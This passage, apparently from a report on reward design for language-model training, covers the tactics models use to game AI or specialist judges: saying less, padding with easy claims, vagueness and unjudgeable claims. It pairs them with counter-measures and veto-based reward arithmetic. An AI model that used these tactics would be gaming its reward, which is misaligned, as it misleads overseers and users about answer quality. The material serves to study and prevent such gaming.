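| Saying less | Observed with AI judges | Very likely if only vetoes affect the reward | Require certain statements |
| Adding easy or irrelevant claims | Observed with AI judges | Likely if the reward is the share of standing claims | Reward relevance |
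| Saying things vaguely | AI judges reward it | Plausible, since vague claims are harder to veto | Require specific details |
| Making unjudgeable claims | Inferred from how rewards work | Plausible if these claims count as standing | Give them no credit |

Several methods combine these counter-measures. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards an answer for making true claims and for covering a list of facts. The list comes from correct statements the original model made, so it can't include facts that model never stated. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) starts with a reward for coverage and adds a test of whether each part of the answer is necessary and correct.

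Fan and Yoon have the judge give an answer three scores on a criterion: how well it meets the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether evidence supports it. The answer receives the lowest of the three as its credit. Their full method, which also revises the criteria during training, raised accuracy on a medical test by 6 to 20 points compared with training with a fixed judge.

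A simple reward based on specialists' vetoes might add 1 point for each relevant claim that stands and deduct c points for each veto. Including a relevant claim then raises the expected reward only if its chance of being vetoed is below 1/(1 + c). With the rates from the running example and a deduction of 1 point, a model gains on average from any relevant claim with more than an 18% chance of being true, because specialists miss so many false ones. Raising that threshold to 80% would require a deduction of 5.25 points.

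Giving unjudged claims no points would also remove the reward for claims 4 and 5, which state the cause and the remedy. The company would have to require answers to include both, and pay for joint panels or experiments to check at least a random sample of them.

The evaluator also needs to remeasure s during training. Suppose specialists catch 90% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones, and a system makes equal numbers of each, so s is 0.60. If training removes all the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, the share of false claims falls from 10% to 5%, but s falls to 0.30. Specialists now veto 6.25% of claims. An evaluator who still uses 0.60 would conclude that only 2.3% of claims are false, when the real figure is 5%.
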